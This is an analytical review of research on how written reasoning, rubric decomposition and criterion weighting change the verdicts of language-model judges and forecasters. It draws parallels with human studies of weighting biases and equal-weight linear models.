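A model answers from text that includes its own reasoning, so it might treat that reasoning as evidence, and a fluent argument could then sway the answer without adding any new information. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this mainly with models that read another model's reasoning. One model reasoned about 500 factual questions and answered them. A second model, the judge, then indicated whether it was certain that each answer was correct. The judge received either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning, and wrote no reasoning of its own.

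Only 23.2% of the answers Qwen3-8B supplied were correct. When the same model judged them, it approved 57.8% without the reasoning and 88.0% with it, and the share of its verdicts that were correct fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find mistakes, while weak ones are easily persuaded by it.

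Agreement can be misleading here, because a judge that rejected every answer would agree with the truth 76.8% of the time. The published figures allow a more informative comparison that separates correct answers from wrong ones. The table gives the share of each that the judge approved, first without the reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Source of the answers | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
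|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% |

After reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning, Claude rejected more of both the correct and the wrong answers, including 44% of the correct ones. Its agreement rose because most of the answers were wrong. The log-odds gap between its approval of correct and wrong answers fell from 3.2 to 2.7, so it had not become better at telling them apart. It may have rejected some correct answers because the reasoning behind them had real flaws.

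DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled the strong judges too. GPT-4o's agreement with the truth fell from 88.0% to 51.6% because it approved nearly every answer. Every answer came with reasoning, so the presence of reasoning couldn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, yet it evidently counted in the answers' favor. GPT-4o's own knowledge of the questions also had less influence, as the gap in log-odds fell from 4.3 to 1.4. Claude's approval rates for correct and wrong answers also moved much closer together. This loss of influence resembles dilution, but many individual verdicts did not move toward the middle. About half of the wrong answers went from "uncertain" to "certain". This is misweighting, in which a persuasive text gains weight at the expense of better evidence.

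Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, on subjects such as the Earth's orbit and the boiling point of water. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the start of the reasoning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. Qwen3-8B's approval rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and 86.0%, respectively. The researchers compare this with a human reader who distrusts an argument that begins badly.

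Dilution could explain these drops as well. The judges could reply only "certain" or "uncertain", so a judge would approve fewer answers whether its confidence slipped toward the middle or it took the digression as a sign of bad reasoning. Asking for a probability instead would distinguish the two explanations, because dilution would move the judge's estimates toward 0.5, while distrust could push them well below it.

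In another test, models judged their own answers immediately after producing them. Qwen3-8B was certain of 61.4% of its answers. As an outside judge, it approved 61.7% when it saw the reasoning and 53.7% when it didn't. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. It was certain of 71.5% of its answers, and as an outside judge it approved 70.9% with the reasoning and 60.2% without it. The two smaller models thus responded to their own reasoning much as they did to reasoning presented from outside. Qwen3-32B approved slightly fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, so seeing the reasoning doesn't always raise approval, even within this family of models.

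### Committing to one line of argument

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's scores in every setting they compared. To see whether the lost spread mattered, they turned each distribution of scores into a judgment using either the mode, which is the most likely score, or the mean, which is the average of all scores from 1 to 9, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a model gives one essay a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.8 and an 8 with probability 0.2. The modes are equal, but the means are 7.4 and 7.2, so the first essay ranks slightly higher. If the model first writes a paragraph on each essay and then gives both a 7 with probability near 1, that difference disappears. Such differences contain information about which text is better. When Llama-3.1-8B scored texts directly, the modes were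 equal for 35% of the pairs in one benchmark, and comparing the means identified the better text in 69% of those ties.

With the mean as the judgment, direct scoring beat chain-of-thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. These comparisons combine four models, two ways of scoring and five groups of texts, so they are far from 40 independent tests, and some of the differences are tiny. The difference between the mean and the mode is more informative. When Llama-3.1-8B scored texts one at a time, it gained 6.6 points without reasoning if the mean was used, but only 2.6 if the mode was used. If reasoning did harm only by drawing attention to the wrong features of a text, it should have hurt both about equally. A narrow distribution would hurt the mean more, because the mean uses the whole distribution.

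Reasoning usually improved accuracy when the model had to choose the better of two texts without scoring them. Accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 48.8% to 69.7% for Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for grading. GPT-4o was the exception, and its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.6% on the same benchmark. The distributions became narrower in this task too, so narrowing doesn't always lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts demands more of a small model, and that the gain from working through the comparison outweighs the lost information.

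A narrow distribution after reasoning may also overstate the model's certainty. The researchers had the model write one chain-of-thought per prompt, always choosing the most likely next word, and measured the spread of scores that followed. A different chain might have led to a different score. If half of a model's possible chains end in a firm 4 and half in a firm 8, the scores after any one chain have no spread, but the combined scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over many chains could therefore recover uncertainty that doesn't show in a single chain.

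This kind of sharpening mainly threatens weak cues. A slight advantage can vanish when the model rounds its impression to one firm score, but a strong cue such as the airline's credit renewal would probably still affect the score. Sharpening is therefore a poor explanation for key evidence losing its influence, unless the model commits to an argument that omits that evidence.

### Wrong weights before the first word

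Models sometimes misweight evidence without writing any reasoning first. Laubrock read models' answers from their next-word probabilities, and if a model normally began with a reasoning section, he closed that section while it was empty. In one task, the models judged 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half written by guests and half made up by paid writers who had never stayed there.

After post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models judged long, detailed reviews to be truthful, although that cue had almost no correlation with truthfulness in these reviews (0.03). The best single cue was first-person pronouns, which were more common in the fake reviews (a correlation of −0.33 with truthfulness), but the models did not use it. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated real from fake reviews well, scoring 2.5 to 3.0 on a sensitivity scale where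 0 is chance, while the models' own answers scored between 0.00 and 0.86.

If one of these models had written an explanation, it might have praised a review's convincing detail and then called the review genuine. A reader could easily conclude that the reasoning had led the model to overrate the detail, although the model already overrated it when answering directly. A bad argument in the explanation therefore doesn't prove that writing it did any harm. This differs from a verdict that is fixed before the reasoning starts, since here reasoning might still change the verdict.

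The hotel results are the least conclusive part of Laubrock's study. Post-training made some models slightly better at the task and others slightly worse, and the analysis of cues is correlational. Post-training also wasn't the source of every bias. Before it, the models tended to treat positive reviews as more credible than negative ones, and post-training largely removed this tendency in all but one of them.

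Training can also correct how a model uses information it already represents. Laubrock gave models negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In two models tested before post-training, classifiers could tell from the internal states whether each statement was true, but one model made only weak use of this information in its answers, and the other's answers ranked true statements below false ones. The models may have responded to whether the city and the country belong together without accounting for the "not". The first stage of post-training largely or completely corrected the answers.

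To test whether training examples cause such changes, Laubrock trained copies of the model OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations. One copy also received about 2,000 German news texts, correctly labeled as written by a person or a machine. Another received the same texts with random labels. The table shows how well the two copies then recognized other kinds of machine-written text, on the same sensitivity scale. A negative score means the copy tended to rank human texts as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

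| Texts judged | Correct labels in training | Random labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correctly labeled examples improved the model's judgments of newspapers and textbooks but made its judgments of chat messages worse than chance. In chats, the model kept relying on features that mark machine-written news, though there they apparently indicate human authorship. Classifiers could still recover authorship from the model's internal states about as well as before. A model can therefore learn cue weights from valid examples and misjudge another kind of text by applying them there, without any reasoning.

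Labeled examples in the prompt can also change how much weight a model gives to evidence. In Laubrock's study, 16 examples reliably raised sensitivity in 8 of 11 tests on chats and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, while two examples hardly helped. Like the weighting rule for the Qwen models, such examples can partly correct poor weighting. However, the models in the study had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may have fewer weighting problems to correct.

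Post-training can also look like sharpening. It raised the standard deviation of the models' log-odds among texts of the same class from 0.2–0.5 to 0.6–2.9. Comparing a reasoning model with a predecessor without post-training would mix this effect with any effect of the reasoning.

### Telling the explanations apart

These mechanisms make different predictions about the airline forecast, for which the direct answer was 0.9.

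| Explanation | Expected effect of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Writing a cue out gives it more influence | Sharpening if the text dwells on the credit renewal, and dilution if the idle facts get as much space |
| The model takes written steps as evidence | Sharpening after a one-sided argument, and dilution after one that finds the picture mixed |
| The model commits to one argument | Sharpening in each run, possibly in different directions |
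| The weights were already wrong | Neither, unless the reasoning strengthens or corrects them |

Only the first two explanations in the table predict dilution, and in both it depends on what the model writes. Both predict more dilution if the model has to comment on every fact in a scratchpad, and less if it quickly identifies the credit renewal in its chain-of-thought and reasons from it.

A researcher could separate those two effects by supplying the reasoning instead of letting the model write it. Two texts could repeat all four facts in the same words and at the same length, but one would end by calling the evidence strong and the other by calling it mixed. The forecasts should differ if the model treats the argument as evidence, and should be the same if only repetition matters. A second comparison could use two texts without conclusions, one repeating only the credit renewal and the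 other only the idle facts. A difference between those forecasts would show that repetition has an effect of its own.

Repeated runs would help to distinguish dilution from commitment to one argument. Dilution should give a forecast near 0.63 in each run. If the model instead commits to whichever argument it happens to start with, half of its forecasts might be 0.99 and half 0.27, which also average 0.63.

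If a model gives evidence the wrong weight before it reasons, the error should show up in its direct answers. If changing the founder's degree from law to engineering moves the forecast even when the model writes no reasoning, the reasoning didn't create that error. Reasoning could still make the error worse, because a model that already favors law degrees may write a sentence praising the degree and then treat that sentence as another reason for confidence. The degree would then affect the forecast more after reasoning than in direct answers, and deleting the sentence before the model gives its number should remove most of the added effect.

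## Does splitting a judgment into sub-questions distort the weights?

When a model reasons in writing and then gives a number, nobody can see the weights behind the number. Decomposition can move those weights into a formula, where anyone can check them, but they may still be wrong. Suppose a company scores a chatbot's answers to medical questions on two criteria. A correct dose is decisive and deserves a weight of 0.7, while clear presentation is minor and deserves 0.3. A clearly presented answer with the wrong dose scores 0.3. Someone then replaces presentation with three criteria (tone, layout and length) and averages all four criteria equally. The same answer passes the three new criteria and scores 0.75.

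Equal weights alone would have raised the score to 0.5, and the split raised it further. If tone, layout and length had shared the original weight of 0.3, the score would not have changed. The harm therefore comes from giving each part as much weight as a whole criterion, not from the split itself.

The weight of the dose fell from 0.7 to 0.25, but this is misweighting rather than dilution, because presentation matters a little and the score moved well past the middle of the scale. Dilution would occur if three of the criteria were uninformative and every answer got half marks on them. A correct dose would then score 0.625 instead of 1, and a wrong dose 0.375 instead of 0. Splitting can also help by accident. Separate criteria for the drug, the amount and the timing would have given the dose a weight of 0.75, close to the original 0.7.

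*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of the problem. In one, an answer that names the wrong capital of France has a heading and a friendly closing, and so outscores the correct answer. In the other, three overlapping criteria all reward the same recommendation, so an answer that includes it beats a more informative one.

### How people weight the parts

People make a similar error when they choose the weights themselves. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes in a value tree, which lists a decision's objectives and the attributes that make up each one. Every tree had three objectives, but the number of attributes varied from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree.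 The bias was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from holistic judgments. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

Another explanation, from *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose someone believes the dose should get a weight of 0.7 and presentation 0.3, but moves only halfway from equal weights to those values. With two criteria, presentation gets 0.4. If presentation is split into three parts, there are four criteria, so each starts at 0.25. Each part of presentation should get 0.1 but ends up at 0.175, which gives presentation a total of 0.525.

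Both explanations concern individuals, but the evidence often consists of group averages. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn that average weights tend toward equality and do not describe individual behavior. If half of a group cares only about price and the other half only about safety, the average weights are equal even though nobody's own weights are. Another experiment, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting an attribute could raise or lower its weight. This experiment suggests that people's weights mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, and do not fully reflect how much more one attribute matters than another.

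Splitting also affects probabilities. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" generally seems more likely than death from "an accident". In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis is its support divided by the total support for it and its alternative. If the airline's survival has a support of 9 and its failure a support of 1, the forecast of survival is 0.9. If naming fuel prices, a strike and a new competitor as possible causes of failure raises the support for failure to 3, the forecast falls to 0.75, although nobody has learned anything new.

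This fall resembles dilution, but no irrelevant fact caused it. Listing ways to survive would have raised the forecast instead, so when a prompt asks a forecasting model to list reasons, it matters which side the reasons support. The theory implies that the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes add up to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

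None of these experiments measured accuracy, but *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) did. In its experiment, 280 people estimated quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, and decomposed ones by a factor of 1.9. For the yearly number of immigrants from Argentina, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 4.9, and decomposed ones by a factor of 47. Decomposition did better on five of six very large quantities and worse on three of four small ones, although only one of those three differences was statistically significant.

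MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the two error factors. Dividing one factor by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large. They argue that decomposition helps when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors don't all go in the same direction. Two parts that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. In the question about Argentina, people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole. Because multiplication fixes how the parts combine, these results are only weak evidence about weights, but they show that the answers to sub-questions can add more error than they remove.

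### The case for equal weights

The best argument for decomposition is that rough weights are usually good enough. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people's predictions of an outcome from several numerical cues with the predictions of a formula that put those cues on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The table shows how well each set of predictions correlated with the outcome.

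| What was predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that a formula gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies. In the first, only 5 of 29 clinical psychologists did better than equal weights. Part of the advantage comes from a formula's perfect consistency, but formulas that copied the judges' own weights were just as consistent and still did worse than equal weights in every study.

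Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. In a study by Einhorn, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical formula using the features they had coded did. If language models have the same strengths and weaknesses, a developer should ask them about each cue separately and combine the answers with a formula.

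Exact weights matter little in many such problems because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly. For two uncorrelated cues X and Y on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. But according to Dawes, this holds only if the cues are good predictors on a common scale, someone knows in advance whether a higher value of each cue should raise or lower the judgment, and that direction stays the same whatever the other cues are.

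A formula in a footnote to the article shows what happens when these conditions fail. For M cues on a common scale, the correlation between their equally weighted sum and the outcome is

r = Σrᵢ / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄),

where rᵢ is the correlation of each cue with the outcome and r̄ is the average correlation among the cues. Three uncorrelated cues that each correlate with the outcome at 0.4 together reach 1.2/√3, or 0.69. Adding three irrelevant cues lowers this to 1.2/√6, or 0.49, because they contribute only noise. Giving one of the three original cues the wrong sign lowers it to 0.4/√3, or 0.23. A single cue with a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.30 when three irrelevant cues join it, so equal weights are a poor choice for the airline forecast.

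Equal weights have limits, because when one cue is strong, the best rule can be to ignore the others. In one of two examples from the article itself, 43 loan officers asked for five financial ratios and judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time on average. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time, compared with about 78% for statistical formulas that used several ratios.

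The other example is the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. Policymakers could not agree on weights, so researchers gave equal weight to stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Experts' ratings on the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so in effect harm counted twice. Dawes presents the result as a success, since the chosen bullet was better in every respect than the one then in use. But counting harm once might have led to a different choice.

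### Overall scores and scores by criterion

Developers now use similar formulas to grade the output of language models. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall score, while with an analytic rubric, the judge scores each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), calls rubrics "atomic" if they reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

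In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on school essays and chatbots' attempts to follow instructions. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows how closely the models' rankings matched people's overall scores, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All prompts contained three examples, and the models scored each criterion in a separate request.

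| Material | GPT-4o, overall score | GPT-4o, criteria combined | Llama, overall score | Llama, criteria combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay topic 1 | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Essay topic 4 | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Essay topic 6 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| Following instructions | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

Analytic rubrics made little difference on most of the essays and did clearly worse on instructions. The examples for the analytic instruction rubric came from other tasks with different questions, so they may have been unhelpful. Without examples, the gap on instructions was smaller but in the same direction, at 0.536 against 0.474 for GPT-4o and 0.470 against 0.421 for Llama.

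To combine the essay criteria, the researchers ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An essay that was much better on four criteria but slightly worse on the fifth did not rank higher. They chose this rule to avoid arbitrary weights, and they describe the resulting agreement as a lower bound. But the rule lets any criterion, however unimportant, block a ranking.

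Llama's large drop on topic 1 may be an example. The instructions for the overall score told scorers to ignore errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, but the analytic rubric for that topic included a criterion for writing conventions. An essay with better arguments but worse spelling might therefore not rank higher. But GPT-4o's score did not drop on the same topic, so the extra criterion alone does not explain Llama's drop.

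For instructions, the combined score was the share of questions answered "yes", which gives every question equal weight. The same human experts gave overall scores and answered the questions, so their answers provide a check on this rule. Their share of "yes" answers agreed with their overall scores at 0.534 or 0.551 (the paper prints both figures), hardly better than GPT-4o's overall score did without examples. The agreement may not be higher because of the equal weights, or because the questions miss something. The overall scores are also noisy, since all three experts gave the same score to only 26% of the outputs.

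### Choosing the sub-questions

A bad result from an analytic rubric can therefore come from the choice of questions, the answers to them, or the rule that combines the answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the questions and the rule together. Its judges tried to pick the better answer in each of 350 difficult pairs, on subjects including mathematics and coding. The table shows how often they were right.

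| Criteria and weights | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the question alone, equal weights | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written after seeing sample answers, equal weights | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Also split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Split and filtered, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 63.5% |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 64.8% |

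Shen and colleagues describe no weighting for the two simpler rubrics, so the equal weights in the table are an assumption. In the full method, a model writes criteria after seeing eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of the samples satisfy. It then discards criteria that overlap with others or that favor a weak model's answers over GPT-4o's. The average number of criteria rises from 7.4 to about 20.

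Better criteria raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42.9% to 70.0%, while better weights added only 3.3 points. This fits Dawes's argument that equal weights do well when the cues are good. It also fits the warning about bad cues, since criteria written from the question alone made both judges less accurate than they were with no rubric. Their accuracy fell below 50%, the level of guessing, perhaps because yes-or-no criteria often produce ties.

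Decomposition does not account for all of the gain over having no rubric. Half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and criteria based on them may have given the judge a correct solution that it would not have found alone. The gain was smaller on a larger set of 10,200 pairs that people had compared, where the full method with equal weights raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.1% to 71.2%.

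A rubric can also leave out the decisive criterion, which then has zero weight however the scores are combined. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared criteria written by a model with criteria written by experts. When the model listed its criteria directly, they covered 52% of the experts' criteria according to one judge and 42% according to another. Having the model build a tree of broad and narrow criteria raised these figures to 57% and 44%.

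Removing overlapping criteria also carries a risk. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and deletes only exact duplicates. It argues that when several roles independently propose similar criteria, their agreement may suggest that the criterion matters, so merging them could give it too little weight. This reasoning doesn't apply when one writer has split a minor point into three.

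### Answering them

Even with a perfect list of questions, the judge may answer them badly. Qian and colleagues edited good responses so that each violated one known criterion, then asked two models which criteria each response failed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the violated criterion and no others in 27% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B in 34%. The test is strict because one wrong verdict anywhere in the rubric counts as a failure. Showing the models the broader headings above each criterion raised the figures to 31% and 37%.

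Asking all the questions at once can make the answers worse. On the questions about instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with people's answers was 0.464 when it answered in separate requests and 0.167 when it answered them together. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the questions' unequal importance may explain why the lower figure falls short of the 0.536 for overall scores. That seems unlikely, because the model and the people answered the same questions. The researchers also noticed that GPT-4o leaned heavily toward "yes" when it answered the questions together, which is a fault in the answers rather than in the rule.

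Newer models may be less sensitive to this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge 5,003 text-criterion pairs. The models saw either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric, and gave a verdict on each criterion in both conditions. The study mainly compared these models with cheaper classifiers, and its conclusions were the same in both conditions. The models did not give an overall score, so the study does not show whether analytic rubrics beat holistic ones.

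Yes-or-no questions do make judges agree more with one another. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, had three models judge 16 chatbots on real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. With overall scores, only 7 of the 16 chatbots had the same rank under the two judges that differed most. With yes-or-no criteria, 14 did, and all 16 did after the researchers removed poor criteria.

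But judges that share a list of criteria can agree and still be wrong, because they also share the list's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed more with one another than with people on all seven test sets with graded scales. For essays by language learners, agreement was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between the judges and the human ratings.

Models may also judge minor criteria less reliably. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed least on the lowest-weighted criteria. Their agreement was 0.477 on these, against 0.566 and 0.532 for the two higher levels, on a scale where 0 is chance. The differences are modest, but they suggest that equal weights can give more influence to the least reliable answers as well as the least important ones.

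### Combining the answers

Qian and colleagues compared several rules for combining the same verdicts on the same criteria. The basic rule used importance scores from 1 to 5 that a model had assigned. The alternatives combined scores within a tree, adjusted for overlap, or did both. Across these rules, accuracy at picking the better response ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with the other.

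The rule seems to matter less than the questions and answers, at least on average. However, the basic rule already took importance into account, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm equal weights would do. An average can also hide serious errors in a few cases. If one response is at least as good as the other on every criterion, any set of positive weights will favor it or produce a tie. The weights decide the outcome only when the criteria conflict, as when one answer is better presented but gives the wrong dose.

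Yang and colleagues try to find better weights by asking a model which criterion is more important in every pair from the rubric. The model compares each pair twice, once in each order, and a preference counts only if the two answers match. A preferred criterion gets a fixed ratio α over the other, and a tie gets a ratio of 1. The method then computes the weights that best fit all these ratios and repeats the comparisons if they contradict one another too much. Yang and colleagues report that these weights consistently beat equal weights on six sets of paired responses.

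This method reduces the problem of splitting but does not remove it. Suppose the model ranks the dose above tone, layout and length, and ranks those three equally. The dose then gets a weight of α/(α + 3). A ratio of α = 3 gives it 0.5, and α would have to be 7 to give it the 0.7 it should have. If presentation is split into six criteria instead of three, a ratio of 3 gives the dose only 0.33. The comparisons record which criterion matters more but not by how much, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had warned that weights based only on rank order can easily be biased.

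The overlap adjustment used by Shen and colleagues reduces the combined influence of tone, layout and length if the three nearly always receive the same verdict. If the three verdicts are equally variable and unrelated to each other or to the dose, the adjustment leaves all four weights equal, because it measures how criteria vary together and not how much they matter. Shen and colleagues recommend it for tasks in which the evidence is spread over many criteria. For a task with one dominant criterion, they would let a model assign the weights, which works only if the model identifies that criterion.

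## What do scratchpads and decomposition do to forecasts?

Forecasts are easier to check than grades, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a forecasting system that came close to the accuracy of human crowds. It searched for news, kept the most relevant articles and summarized them. A model then used reasoning to produce several forecasts, and the system combined them into one. Later researchers reused the scratchpads that Halawi and colleagues wrote for the reasoning step.

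A typical forecasting scratchpad has seven steps:

1. Restate the question in more detail.
2. Give a few reasons why the answer might be no, and rate the strength of each.
3. Do the same for yes.
4. Weigh the reasons as a superforecaster would (a person with an exceptional record of forecasting).
5. State a first probability.
6. Consider whether it is too confident or not confident enough, and whether anything is missing, such as the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen.
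7. Give the final probability.

This version comes from *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025). *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) used nearly the same steps. Steps 2 and 3 could dilute strong evidence because they require a few reasons on each side, even if only one side has a good one. For the airline, a model would have to find something to set against the credit renewal, though it can mark filler reasons as weak when it rates them. Step 6 could push the forecast either way, but Karkar and Chopra's prompt includes a sample answer that dwells on unexpected events, and a model might copy its caution.

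### Thirty-eight prompts and a hundred questions

Listing reasons has sometimes made people's predictions slightly worse. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how instructions like this affect language models' forecasts. They compared 37 prompts with a plain one on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with human forecasters. They resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

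The plain prompt asked for a percentage in a fixed format but did not forbid reasoning, so it only approximates asking for a direct answer. The table shows how some of the other prompts changed the Brier score and how far the average forecast was from 50%. A minus sign on the Brier score change means better forecasts.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
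| Plain | – | 13.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Imagine 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two prompts differed significantly from the plain one, and both made forecasts worse. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so the gain from chain-of-thought was about 5%. In a simpler analysis, the two base-rate prompts and a prompt to name a general principle first improved forecasts significantly. That analysis is weaker because it treats every forecast as independent, even though the same questions and models recur.

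In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, added others from earlier research and automatic prompt writers, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The scratchpad from Halawi and colleagues changed the Brier score by +0.003 and the seven-step version by +0.004, but neither change was significant. Combining the base-rate prompt with chain-of-thought made no difference. The only prompt with a significant effect was a procedure based on conditional odds, which made forecasts worse by 0.023. This effect was not significant in the simpler analysis once they corrected for the number of prompts. Results for the reasoning models were similar.

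### Did the forecasts move toward the middle?

In the first study, 34 of the 37 prompts increased the average distance of forecasts from 50%, whereas dilution should reduce it. The 34 included the prompt that asked for pros and cons. Only two prompts reduced the distance, one that told the model to reread the question and one that warned against being influenced by initial values.

A more extreme forecast is better only if it is on the right side. Let e be the forecast minus 0.5, and let s be 1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The squared error of a forecast is then

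0.25 + e² − e × s.

The e² term worsens the Brier score as forecasts become more extreme, and the e × s term improves it when they lean toward the actual outcome. Based on the published means and standard deviations, e² averages about 0.036 for the plain prompt, 0.053 for chain-of-thought and 0.063 for Bayesian reasoning. If chain-of-thought had made forecasts more extreme without making them lean any further toward the truth, it would have worsened the Brier score by 0.017. In the simple averages, it improved the score by 0.016, so the forecasts must have leaned about 3 points further toward what actually happened.

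On the same assumption, Bayesian reasoning should have worsened the score by 0.027, and the actual decline was 0.025. So it sharpened the forecasts, making them bolder with almost no extra information about the outcomes.

The gain from chain-of-thought may not come from better weighing of evidence, though. The average forecast was 45.3% with the plain prompt. The five prompts with the lowest averages (42.7% to 43.5%), including chain-of-thought, all improved the Brier score in the main analysis, while the five with the highest (47.0% to 47.9%) all worsened it. We would expect this pattern if most questions resolved to no, because any prompt that lowered the forecasts would then help, even if it didn't improve how models weighed the evidence.

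### How a forecasting procedure can go wrong

The Bayesian prompt told the model to start from a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information. But the prompt gave no information beyond the question, so the model had to supply its own, and items from the same memory easily overlap. Suppose a model starts the airline at even odds, multiplies them by 9 because the lender renewed its credit, and then multiplies by 9 again because creditors seem confident. The odds become 81 to 1 and the forecast 0.99, although the second item only repeats the first. Double counting would explain why this prompt produced the most extreme forecasts, but nobody has checked the models' reasoning for it. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest more generally that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing it.

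The most harmful prompt had the model propose five candidate answers, evaluate each, and choose the best. Choosing one discards the information in the other four. If the candidates for the airline range from 0.6 to 0.95, averaging them keeps some of the uncertainty, but a model that picks the best-argued candidate may well land at one end of that range.

With event decomposition, the risk is instead that a longer list of events lowers the forecast without any new evidence. The prompt asked for the probability of each key event and then for a combined forecast that accounted for how probabilities compound. If the airline needs its lender, affordable fuel and a year without strikes, and each has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.86. With three more such conditions, it is 0.74. Forecasts don't seem to have fallen this way in general, since the average under event decomposition was 46.0%,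 slightly above the plain prompt's. The small and insignificant loss of accuracy at least fits the human experiments, in which decomposition helped with some quantities and hurt with others.

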